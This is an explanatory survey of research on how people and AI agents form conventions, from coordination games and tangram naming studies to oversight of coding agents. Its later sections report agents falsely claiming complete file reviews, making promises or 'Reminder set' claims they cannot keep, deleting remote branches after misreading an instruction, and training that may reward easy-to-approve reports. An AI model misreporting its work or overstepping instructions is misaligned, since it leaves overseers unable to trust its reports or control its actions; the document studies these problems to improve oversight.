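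The agent's training has three stages. First, many agents train by self-play, and each then plays with every other. Agents with similar scores across partners are grouped together, and each group is treated as a convention. Next, adaptive partners are trained, each with only some of the conventions. One might follow conventions A and C but not B. Finally, the agent itself trains with both fixed and adaptive partners, without any label showing which kind it has. It gets the best results if it first tries a high-value convention, keeps to it if the partner follows, and otherwise switches to the partner's convention.

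Sriraman and colleagues tested it in three games, in which two players have to choose the same action in each of 20 rounds, meet at one of six landmarks, or build an object together by one of five methods. The table compares it with Strouse and colleagues' method in the versions of these games where every convention has a different value. Scores with fixed partners are low partly because some of those partners can follow only a poor convention.

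| Game | Partner | Strouse and colleagues' method | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Same action | Adaptive | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks | Adaptive | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building | Fixed | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Building | Adaptive | 14.5 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay's advantage with adaptive partners is large in the building game, where older agents tended to wait for each other. In the first game, its advantage over Sarkar and colleagues' method, which scored 48.1 with adaptive partners, is smaller. Trying a better convention also wastes time when the partner can't change. In the first game, ConventionPlay spent three to six rounds out of sync with a fixed partner, while most other agents matched their partner within three. Sriraman and colleagues put the resulting loss at 0 to 5%, but in a version of the building game where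 only some of the conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best older method scored 81.3.

All the partners were simulated, so the results don't show how people would react. A person might take the agent's first few moves for mistakes and correct them, or give up on the agent. She might also disagree with the agent about which convention is best, since the agent has only the score to compare them by.

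### Who crosses first

At a road crossing, a pedestrian and a driver have a few seconds to agree who goes first, usually without speaking. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and each can only speed up or slow down. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If they collide, both lose all their points and are also fined, the car 100 points and the pedestrian 150.

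From 3,456 games between 96 people, Yang and colleagues drew three principles that distinguished good encounters from bad ones:

- **Outcome predictability:** it soon becomes clear who will go first.
- **Value alignment:** one player claims priority and the other yields. Yang and colleagues express each player's behaviour as an angle, from 0° for purely selfish to 90° for purely altruistic. In good encounters the two angles add up to about 90°. The total is lower when both rush and higher when both hold back.
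- **Advantage awareness:** the player who is closer, faster or has less to lose tends to go first.

Like the tenth lever, the third principle gives two strangers a difference that both can see. When Yang and colleagues had identical agents play each other, those without this principle did worse because they had no basis for deciding which should yield.

Yang and colleagues wrote the three principles into the instructions for five language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four sets of instructions. Twenty-four new participants played against these networks. With the three principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with a bare description of the game, and 43% higher than the average for two people in the first experiment. But it was only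 12% higher than with a simple instruction to put avoiding collisions first, so the bare version's poor play accounts for much of the nearly fourfold difference.

Imitating people's games directly worked less well, and a network that imitated only the best games did worse than those that also learned from poorer ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this network had never seen how to recover from a bad start. The participants believed they might be playing against each other, but every opponent was a network. People who know a car is driving itself may test it or trust it less, just as drone crews behaved differently when they thought the pilot was synthetic.

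A convention can work smoothly and still not be one people would choose. Here, the car was more likely to go first even when neither player had a head start, because a collision hurt the pedestrian more. The instructions therefore advised the car to be somewhat bolder and the pedestrian to be more careful. This advice raises the combined score in the game, but on a real street it would give priority to whoever is less likely to be hurt, and a city might well want self-driving cars to do the opposite.

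### Who steers, and whether she can tell

The training method affects how much say a person has in choosing the convention. A self-play agent that doesn't adapt imposes its own convention, although nobody designed it to lead. Strouse and colleagues' agent lets the person choose, within the range of partners it trained with. ConventionPlay's agent leads as long as its partner seems able to follow. A person could get her own convention by refusing to adapt, because the agent eventually follows. But she would have to realise that a choice was being made, and if she considerately adjusts to an odd move, the agent will lead her.

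In *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (2021), Emma van Zoelen and her colleagues studied how such changes happen. Eighteen people searched an area with a robot on a leash, and either partner could follow the other's pull or resist it. In the videos, the partners kept to one pattern for a time, then suddenly shifted to another. Other changes were gradual or came after some back-and-forth over who should lead. People were unaware of many of the adjustments they made.

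Van Zoelen and her colleagues therefore named the patterns so that people and robots could eventually discuss them. In what they call co-learning, partners alternate between adapting to each other and communicating about what worked, so that they can keep it. Periods of stable behavior are a natural time to communicate. After five deliveries by the same route, an agent could display "I bring the onions and you bring the dishes" and offer to swap. Interrupting while the partners are still changing their behavior would be less useful, since there is no settled habit to name yet.

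A cook who can name a convention still can't change it by herself. On Lewis's account, anyone who abandons a convention alone does worse, even if everybody would prefer another one. Sweden moved its traffic from the left of the road to the right in 1967 by having all drivers switch at the same hour. If the cook starts walking anticlockwise around the ring while the agent still goes clockwise, they will collide. She can change the convention only if the agent accepts her instruction and switches when she does, and none of the agents tested with people in Overcooked could take such an instruction. Partners who can talk can agree on a change more easily, though they also form conventions in the words they use.

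## Conventions formed in conversation: people and language models describing shapes

Researchers study how partners settle on words by having them play a repeated reference game. One player, the describer, knows which of several pictures is the target and describes it. The other, the picker, has the same pictures in a different order and has to choose the target. The pictures are often tangrams, figures that are made of simple geometric shapes and have no established names. Each picture is the target several times.

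In 1986 Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs showed how the descriptions get shorter. A describer might start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, say only "martini", with no loss of accuracy. This agreed name is a convention in Lewis's sense, but many psychologists call it a conceptual pact and use "convention" only for what a whole community shares.

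A short name is specific to the pair that settled on it. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the picker after six rounds in a 1992 experiment, describers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again with the new partner. People who overhear only the end of a game often can't understand the names. A supervisor who joined a team late would have the same difficulty, unless the partners had written down what the names meant in something like a project file.

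### Learning one partner's words

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *From Partners to Populations*, explain both the shortening and the fresh start with a hierarchical Bayesian model. Each player has beliefs at two levels: what words mean to people in general (Θ), and what they mean to a particular partner k (φₖ). After seeing how the partner behaves (Dₖ), the player updates both:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

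The first term on the right is the probability that the partner would have behaved this way if they used words as φₖ specifies. The second is how likely that usage is in the community, and the third is what the player already believed about the community.

The numbers in this example are invented. A describer thinks a figure looks like a skater, but expects only 30% of people to see it that way. Someone who sees a skater would pick the right figure from her description nine times in ten, and anyone else would do so three times in ten. If her partner picks correctly, the probability that he sees a skater rises from 30% to 56%. A second correct pick raises it to 79%, and a third to 92%.

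She chooses her words by weighing the chance of being understood against the length of the message, where w is the importance of brevity:

value of a description = (1 − w) × log P(partner picks the right figure) − w × length

At 30% she needs the extra words, but at 92% "skater" is probably enough.

With a new partner she starts again from the community level, which has moved only a little. If her original 30% carries the same weight as having met ten people, three of whom saw a skater, then meeting one more person who sees a skater raises it to 4 in 11, or 36%, and meeting five such people raises it to 8 in 15, or 53%. This fits a 2010 experiment by Fay and colleagues, in which people drew concepts for one partner after another. They started afresh with their first few partners, but their first drawings for later partners were closer to the ones they had already settled on. The experiment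 had only four groups of eight people, so Hawkins and colleagues ran a larger one online to test their model.

After a misunderstanding, each partner may switch to the other's meaning for a word. If the describer says "skater" for figure 4 and the picker chooses figure 7, he learns that she uses the word for figure 4, while she learns that he uses it for figure 7. The model gives more weight to recent rounds, so the effect of an early misunderstanding can fade.

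A language model can learn from the transcript of a game in much the way this theory requires. But it has no natural reason to be brief, because producing extra words doesn't tire it.

### GPT-5 as a partner

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. The first experiment retained data from 109 people. Each pair played 50 rounds, in five blocks that each used the same ten human-like tangram figures once. The partners swapped the roles of describer and picker after every round. The picker couldn't ask questions, but both players saw the target and the picker's choice afterwards. Nobody told the people whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

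To measure shared wording, the researchers compared each description with the pair's previous description of the same figure. They divided the number of distinct words that appeared in both descriptions by the number that appeared in either. For example, "leaping dancer with raised arm" and "leaping dancer" share two of five distinct words, so their overlap is 0.4.

| | Two people | Person and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
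|---|---|---|---|
| Correct picks, first block | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Correct picks, last block | 93% | about 70% | about 99% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | between the other two | 58 |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | about 30 | 56 |
| Overlap in wording, last block | 0.43 | 0.30 | about twice that of two people |
| Descriptions that relied on a likeness | 68% | 24% | 5% |

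People compared a shape to something, such as an ice skater, and then shortened the description to that comparison. The copies of GPT-5 mostly described geometry, reached 99% accuracy by the fourth block, and hardly shortened their descriptions. Dropping words lowers the overlap measure, so their overlap is high partly because they dropped so few.

In the mixed pairs, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 didn't adopt. They also wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people. GPT-5 kept significantly more of its earlier wording after a correct pick than after a wrong one when it described a figure to another copy of itself, but not when it described one to a person.

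To test whether GPT-5 was simply too wordy for people, Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment with 142 people, some of whom played with a GPT-5 instructed to describe shapes by what they resembled, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. The descriptions in these games became as short as those between people. Accuracy rose slightly compared with the original instructions, but shared wording did not increase significantly, and both stayed clearly below the level of human pairs. However, when two copies of GPT-5 played together with the new instructions, they were brief, consistent and accurate.

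Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's names. Two copies of GPT-5 share their training and architecture, and two people share human perception. The explanation is plausible, and the second experiment makes some others less likely, because there GPT-5 wrote short messages and kept more of its wording after a success. But the evidence is indirect, since the researchers didn't measure how either side interpreted the figures.

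The new instructions also made GPT-5's weakness harder to notice. With them, 59% of people paired with GPT-5 thought their partner was human, up from 12% with the original instructions, but these pairs still made many more mistakes than human pairs.

### Who describes and who picks

Because the partners took turns, these averages mix a person's attempts to direct GPT-5 with GPT-5's attempts to direct a person. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, kept the roles fixed. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which process images as well as text.) Four times, the describer had to get the picker to put 12 pictures of baskets in the right order, and the two could exchange as many messages as they liked. The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

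| Describer | Picker | Pairs | Accuracy over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of all at first, with no significant change |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | Started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% |

As describer, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or added new details to a description that had already worked. Some people asked it to clarify, without success, and gave up. Pairs in which the person was the describer needed more words and more messages than any other kind of pair. This arrangement is the most like a person directing an agent, and taking the lead did not make the person's work easier.

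The decline among pairs of GPT-5.2 seems to contradict the near-perfect scores of the GPT-5 pairs, so members of both research groups ran a joint follow-up. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of the newer GPT-5.5 played five rounds with the baskets under two sets of instructions. When asked for informative but concise messages, the GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and the GPT-5.5 pairs 710, and neither shortened their messages much. Explicitly telling the describer to shorten its descriptions from round to round reduced the totals by 63% and 76%, respectively. In the last round, GPT-5.5's descriptions of all 12 baskets totalled 33 words, and accuracy was still high. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 92.5%, and some short names, such as "dark round basket", fitted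 more than one basket.

The researchers attribute the earlier disagreement to the instructions. The instructions explain when models shorten their messages, but the two original studies hardly disagreed about that, since both found that models stay wordy unless told otherwise. The instructions don't explain why accuracy rose in one study and fell in the other, because the GPT-5 pairs reached 99% without any special prompt. Memory is a more likely cause. In the first basket study, the model no longer had the pictures from earlier rounds, so it couldn't connect an old description with its basket. Jones and colleagues kept earlier pictures available, and so did the follow-up, where accuracy was high under both sets of instructions. But nobody has yet varied the model's memory while keeping everything else the same.

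The first basket study also had GPT-5.2 play with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy in the last round ranged from 8% to 63%, lower than when GPT-5.2 played with itself. This is consistent with different models interpreting the pictures differently, but the researchers ran each combination at most twice.

### Shared words without a shared history

Two copies of a model may use the same words because they settled on them together or because any copy would use them. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a tangram game and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs. They then made artificial pairs of players who had never played together, by matching rounds from different pairs that concerned the same figure at a similar stage of the game. If shared wording depends on the partner,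 it should be rarer in the artificial pairs.

Among people, about one turn in five in the real pairs contained wording that both partners used, and the odds of this were nearly seven times as high as in the artificial pairs. Among agents, an average of 98% of turns contained shared wording in both the real and the artificial pairs.

The scores were so close to 100% that this measure could hardly have shown a difference between the agent pairs. GPT-5's turns were also about eight times as long as people's, so some overlap was almost certain. The agents had little time to develop names because a session ended as soon as one of them gave away the target's label. They referred to each figure fewer than two times on average, compared with almost four times for people. A second measure, which tracked the amount of shared wording from round to round, did show a small difference between real and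 artificial agent pairs. The test is therefore good evidence that agreement between copies doesn't prove they have a pact, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 can't form one.

The two tangram games also differed in how much the agents needed to learn. In the game used by Wang and colleagues, the figures differed in colour and size as well as shape, so a thorough description usually worked without any history, and the agents succeeded in 95% of rounds. In the game used by Jones and colleagues, the copies of GPT-5 failed almost half the time at first, so they must have learned something from the feedback. Neither result is much evidence of how the model would do with a person, just as the Hanabi agents' scores with their own training partners didn't predict their scores with other partners.

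### Training a model to say less

Instructions to be brief apply regardless of what the model's partner has understood. Some researchers have instead tried to train models to recognise when they can say less.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained a language model on examples from 2,000 television scripts. They used software to find places where the dialogue mentions something again in fewer words. The model learned to prefer the shorter wording for these later mentions. For first mentions, it learned to prefer the original wording, so that it wouldn't use a short name before the listener could know what it meant.

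They tested the models on a game in which the describer must describe an everyday object without naming it. Over six repetitions, a version of Google's Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and a version of Meta's Llama by 14%. Accuracy also improved. People got down to an average of 17 characters, but that excludes the 36% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, perhaps because they had misunderstood the task. The picker was always another language model, so the test doesn't show how well people would understand the trained models' messages.

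Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested their method with people in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. They trained one copy of Gemma as a describer by having it play with another copy as the picker. The describer produced four descriptions of each target, and the picker responded to each one. The training then favoured the shortest description that worked over all those that were longer or failed.

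Suppose the target is a photo of a red kite on a beach, and one of the other photos shows a blue kite. The model tries "two people flying a red kite on a sandy beach", "red kite on a beach" and "kite", and only "kite" fails, because it fits both photos. If the model is rewarded only for success, the first two descriptions score the same, so it doesn't learn to leave anything out. "Kite" would score highest if only brevity were rewarded. With both rewards, the model learns to use "red kite on a beach". Once that description has worked, "beach kite" may be enough the next time, so the shortest description that works gets shorter as the game goes on.

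A model trained with a reward for success alone wrote messages that became 7% longer over the course of a game. A simulated picker did hardly better than chance with a model rewarded for brevity alone. When a model trained with both rewards played with people as pickers, its messages about photographs became 41% shorter while success rose by 15%. For tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to this model than to models trained without a reward for brevity. The model trained for success alone was more accurate, but its messages were much longer.

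These person–model pairs succeeded where the pairs with GPT-5 had failed, but their task was easier. The person chose from four pictures instead of ten, and the model always gave the descriptions. The person therefore only had to learn the model's names, and the model never had to understand a name the person had made up. Vaduguru and colleagues have shown that a model can lead a person to a convention, but it is not yet known whether the same training would help a model follow a person's convention. Following matters more for human control, because the person in charge of a team gives most of the instructions.

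Brevity can also deprive a person of information. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model might get someone to choose a product in a short conversation by leaving out something she ought to know. In a team, rewarding the model when the person takes the intended action would have the same flaw, because she also needs to know enough to object.

### Gestures and speech in building tasks

In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, Maeda, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) studied how people instruct each other to build small towers of blocks. In an online experiment with 49 pairs, one person typed instructions and the other built two towers. At first the instructors mostly described single blocks, but over four repetitions such references fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per trial, while references to whole towers, such as "upside down U", rose from 0.6 to 1.1. The vocabularies of different pairs also diverged, as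 expected if each pair was forming its own conventions.

In a second experiment, 20 pairs built towers from Lego blocks in separate rooms. A headset recorded the instructor's voice and hand movements, and the builder heard the voice and saw the moving hands projected over her table. She could reply only with a photo of what she had built. Success rose from 74% in the first repetition to 98% in the fourth, and the instructions became shorter.

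The instructors conveyed the familiar shape with a word or gesture, but often used both speech and gesture to describe what had changed since last time, such as the tower's position or the way it faced. Cutting every message to one or two words would have removed this useful repetition. An agent learning from such instructions would have to notice which parts the person emphasised as well as which names she used.

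Maeda and colleagues also extended the Bayesian approach to combined speech and gesture. In simulations, their agents learned to refer to whole towers and changed how they combined words and gestures over time. No person has yet worked with these agents. A designer would also find it hard to anticipate the names people choose. The researchers called one of their three towers "tree", but participants used that word only four times and usually called it "T" or "cross".

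## Language-model agents in office and software work

People who hand work to a language-model agent also instruct it in words, but those words have to last longer than the names in a picture game. The agent may act on Friday on an instruction typed on Monday, and its report may go to a colleague who took no part in the conversation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering makes up nearly half of the actions agents take through its public programming interface.

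Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they keep coding agents under control. The researchers describe four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They had asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work, so these categories partly reflect the interview questions. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

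### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a developer maintains an online shop's payment software. She wants an agent to add partial refunds, so that a customer who returns one of three items gets back the price of that item.

She starts overseeing the agent before she describes the task. She can keep a file of standing instructions for it, list commands it may not run, and deny it access to the live payment records. One of the developers interviewed called his instruction file "the most important asset", while another had hardly touched the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent then did, and one used an agent that a different team had set up. A written instruction is weaker than a policy enforced by separate software, because the agent may misread it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists an incident in which an agent misinterpreted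 an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code kept on a server.

Next, she and the agent draft a plan. If she writes only "add partial refunds", the agent has to decide whether to refund the delivery charge, how to round the tax, and what to do if the customer paid with a voucher. One developer complained that agents settle such questions differently in different parts of a project, because they forget what they decided hours earlier. Developers therefore split a job into small pieces that they can test separately, and some write the most important lines of code themselves. Developers found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needs and whether explaining a task would take more effort than the agent saves.

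*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system in which the agent turns a request into a list of steps that the user can edit before the agent starts work. The interface then shows how many steps are complete. The system's designers expected users to contribute knowledge of how the task should be done and, in some fields, to plan better than the agent. They also expected that a user who had approved the plan could watch the agent less closely, which is reasonable only if the agent follows the plan.

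While the agent writes the refund code, the developer can read its log and stated reasoning. The developers interviewed rarely did this, and most who looked only glanced. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too small and quick to need watching. Some developers took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Correcting an agent midway seldom worked, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, these agents were fairly observable but not very directable.

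Watching may matter more now that some runs take longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of a Claude Code run rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

The developers discussed reviewing an agent's work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight. One approved every line, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations not meant for real use. Code written by an agent takes longer to check than one's own, and one developer spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. Each correction also needs another review, because the agent may have changed other parts of the code while making it.

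The amount of code agents produce makes it harder to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after agents arrived. Nobody can check that much code line by line every week and still do other work.

### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers using four shortcuts. Developers assumed that the agent had done what its plan said, that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that a quick look would reveal any serious problem. They also tended to trust the agent when they worked in an unfamiliar programming language or library. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can examine, and do not settle which are safe.

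Each can fail on the refund task. The plan may be to round the tax on each item, while the code rounds it on the total. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same mistake as the code. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But if both agents learned from similar material, the developer may be counting one piece of evidence twice, as when the pilot and the diversion planner relied on the same weather report.

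A developer who skims an agent's final report relies on it being true. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested such reports in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files, each small enough for the models to read in full, and compared each agent's report with the record of the files it had opened. The tasks included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether a payments service was ready to release.

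The researchers tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, over 1,140 runs. The agent opened every file in 32% of runs. In 13% it missed some files and said so, in 19% it missed some without mentioning it, and in 36% it falsely claimed a complete review. About four out of five incomplete reviews therefore came with a misleading report. Agents told to delegate parts of the work to other agents covered more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, most of the reports were misleading.

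The test leniently counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. A language model sorted the reports into these categories, so some may be misclassified. Treating silence as misleading is fair here, because the instructions asked agents to explain what their review had covered.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed everything missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. If the agents had admitted that their review was incomplete, the developer would have known that someone still had to check the remaining files, though the agents themselves would not have found more defects.

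### Promises that an agent can't keep

Agents also say what they will do later. Suppose the tests of the refund code take an hour, and the agent writes that it will tell the developer when they finish. If it runs only when she sends it a message, it will never tell her unprompted. She may keep waiting for its report, as Tambe's helicopters waited for a scout that had crashed.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study such promises as social commitments, in which the agent is the debtor and the user is the creditor. A commitment is empty if the agent promises to do something after its current turn that nothing in its tools or runtime can carry out. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back. There are three ways for a promise to be empty:

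- **The agent lacks the tool.** It promises to email a summary but has no access to email.
- **The agent won't be running.** It promises a reminder tomorrow but has no means of scheduling one.
- **Someone else would have to act.** It promises that a colleague will call back but has no way to pass on the request.

All of this depends on how the agent is set up, so software can detect an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it. Tang and colleagues also count two related failures. In a false action claim, the agent says "Reminder set" without having set one. In an unanchored promise, the agent promises a reminder and has a tool to set one, but never calls the tool.

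The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for an agent to send a reminder, monitor something, call back, deliver work later or remember something for next time. They sent these to four small models with publicly available weights (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) and to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Some versions of the agent had no tools. Others had basic tools such as a clock, either alone or with a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff.

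With no tools and no information about when they would run, the small models failed in 45.9% of replies: 37.2% contained empty commitments and 8.7% contained false action claims. Under the same conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies, and it made no false action claims in the whole test. It mostly replied that it couldn't do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could do it.

These failure rates depend heavily on which requests are used. Tang and colleagues found almost no suitable requests in real chat logs, and wrote just over half of their requests from templates. The small models failed on 52% of the template requests, compared with 26% of real voice-assistant commands and 12% of requests to customer support. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own. People who checked a sample disagreed with about three in ten of the failures it had flagged. Even if the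 model was wrong in all such cases, the small models' failure rate of 45.9% would still be at least 31.5%.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. They told the model when it would run and what it could remember, told it to call the right tool or admit it couldn't help, or checked each reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones. The first row of the table gives the original rates, and the other rows give the changes in percentage points.

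| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 7% |
| Facts about the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

When the agent had no way to follow up, the facts turned many empty promises into honest refusals. They did not help when it had a scheduler, because knowing that it won't run tomorrow doesn't make a model set a reminder. The instructions made some models decline reminders they could have set.

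Rewriting gave the best results, but they may be inflated because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the outcome. Rewriting also can't add a missing tool call. The developer with the refund tests would still get no message when the tests finished, but she would know that she had to check them herself.

### Written goals that go out of date

A plan can also mislead an agent because it is out of date. Suppose the refund plan requires a manager's approval for anything over £50. The team drops the rule in a meeting, but nobody edits the file. The following week, the agent reads the plan and builds an approval screen that the developer no longer wants.

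In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Microsoft Research in two teams and in their own workspace. The first team analysed biological data and kept notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared store for its agents. Before an analysis, an agent would ask the team structured questions, one at a time. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question; they might not otherwise have noticed that they disagreed. The team talked such differences through, but much of this discussion never reached the store. A specialist who took over a piece of work might receive the code without the reasons for it.

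The second team did machine-learning research and planned its work in two-week periods. Its members sometimes thought they were pursuing the same objective when they had different priorities in mind, and found out only at the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more material than any one person could follow.

Lindley and colleagues tried to record nearly everything in their own workspace, the Assembly, including goals, specifications and transcripts of 186 meetings, in a form that agents could read. The agents consulted the goals and specifications first, but these often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed in meetings and in conversations with agents. Anyone could find an old goal, but it was hard to tell whether the team still held it, and keeping more records did not solve this. Lindley and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which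 files of background information made agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful.

They describe the pattern as a cycle. A team *builds* enough shared understanding to proceed, and people and agents *act* on it. Their interpretations then *drift* apart as the work changes, until the team *rebuilds* its understanding. Drift is sometimes useful, because specialists can see different things in the same plan and still work together. It becomes a problem when one member's next action depends on something another no longer accepts.

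Checking every file before every action would take too long, so Lindley and colleagues recommend rebuilding at "consequential moments", when nobody is sure whether a goal or plan still holds and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. For instance, before changing how the shop pays out money, the agent could show the developer the £50 rule, say when the team wrote it, and ask whether it still applies. A small change to the wording of a receipt would not justify the interruption.

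Lindley and colleagues developed the framework from these three cases, one of which was their own work, and have not yet tested whether it helps a new team. They also leave open how a system would recognise a consequential moment. An agent that doesn't know about Thursday's meeting has little reason to doubt the plan, so it would have to rely on other clues, such as how old the file is or how hard the action is to reverse.

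### What fewer approvals mean

Claude Code asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic, users accept 93% of these requests. Over time, they may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the company calls approval fatigue.

Users can also let the agent proceed without asking for approval. In the company's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

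Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, but step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. This may be right. Among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are consistent with people having learned when to rely on the agent, but a better model could have produced them even if users were paying less attention.

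The rise in interruptions has other possible causes. Users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, only by interrupting it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Interruptions also don't always correct a mistake. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups.

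The 93% acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. If seven of every hundred proposed actions are bad, a careful user who refuses exactly those seven and a careless one who refuses seven at random both accept 93%. To tell whether users have good reason to trust the agent or are just paying less attention, researchers would need to know what share of the bad actions users stop, and whether it rises or falls with experience. Anthropic's figures don't include this.

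Oversight also depends partly on the agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. This suggests it has some ability to recognise its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and each question can hold up the work until someone replies, as Friday's did. An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, so the user still has to notice those mistakes herself.

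### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current agents erode the abilities people need to supervise them. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over from it. Passi also co-wrote the study of developers.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse in several ways. The user has to supervise the agent while doing her own task. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, so she falls back on quick judgements. Like the drone operators, she may also lose skill and awareness, which makes her more likely to approve a poor plan because it reads well.

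Smyth and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signals of what users accept. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour reports that are easy to approve over accurate ones. The false claims of complete reviews are what this loop would produce, but the researchers did not test what caused them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for companies that build agents and companies that use them. In the refund task, the developer could write down her own approach to vouchers before she sees the agent's plan, so that the plan doesn't shape her view. The agent could present finished work for review as a whole instead of asking about each step, but always stop before an action with serious consequences. Her employer could have her write some code without the agent, limit the length of her review sessions,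 and make sure that whoever approves the code gains nothing from a quick release. The employer could also insert known errors into the agent's work to see whether she catches them.

Some of these measures would be unpopular. The paper concedes that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, and that measuring how carefully someone reviews is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to judge a reviewer's performance, and the reviewer might then learn to look careful without being careful. A developer with a deadline may also see little benefit in extra steps.

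The best objection to the paper is that it overstates the harm, which will fade as people adapt, as they did with search engines. Anthropic's figures on interruptions fit this view. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts on the user's authority. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their first point shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that people fail to improve at it.

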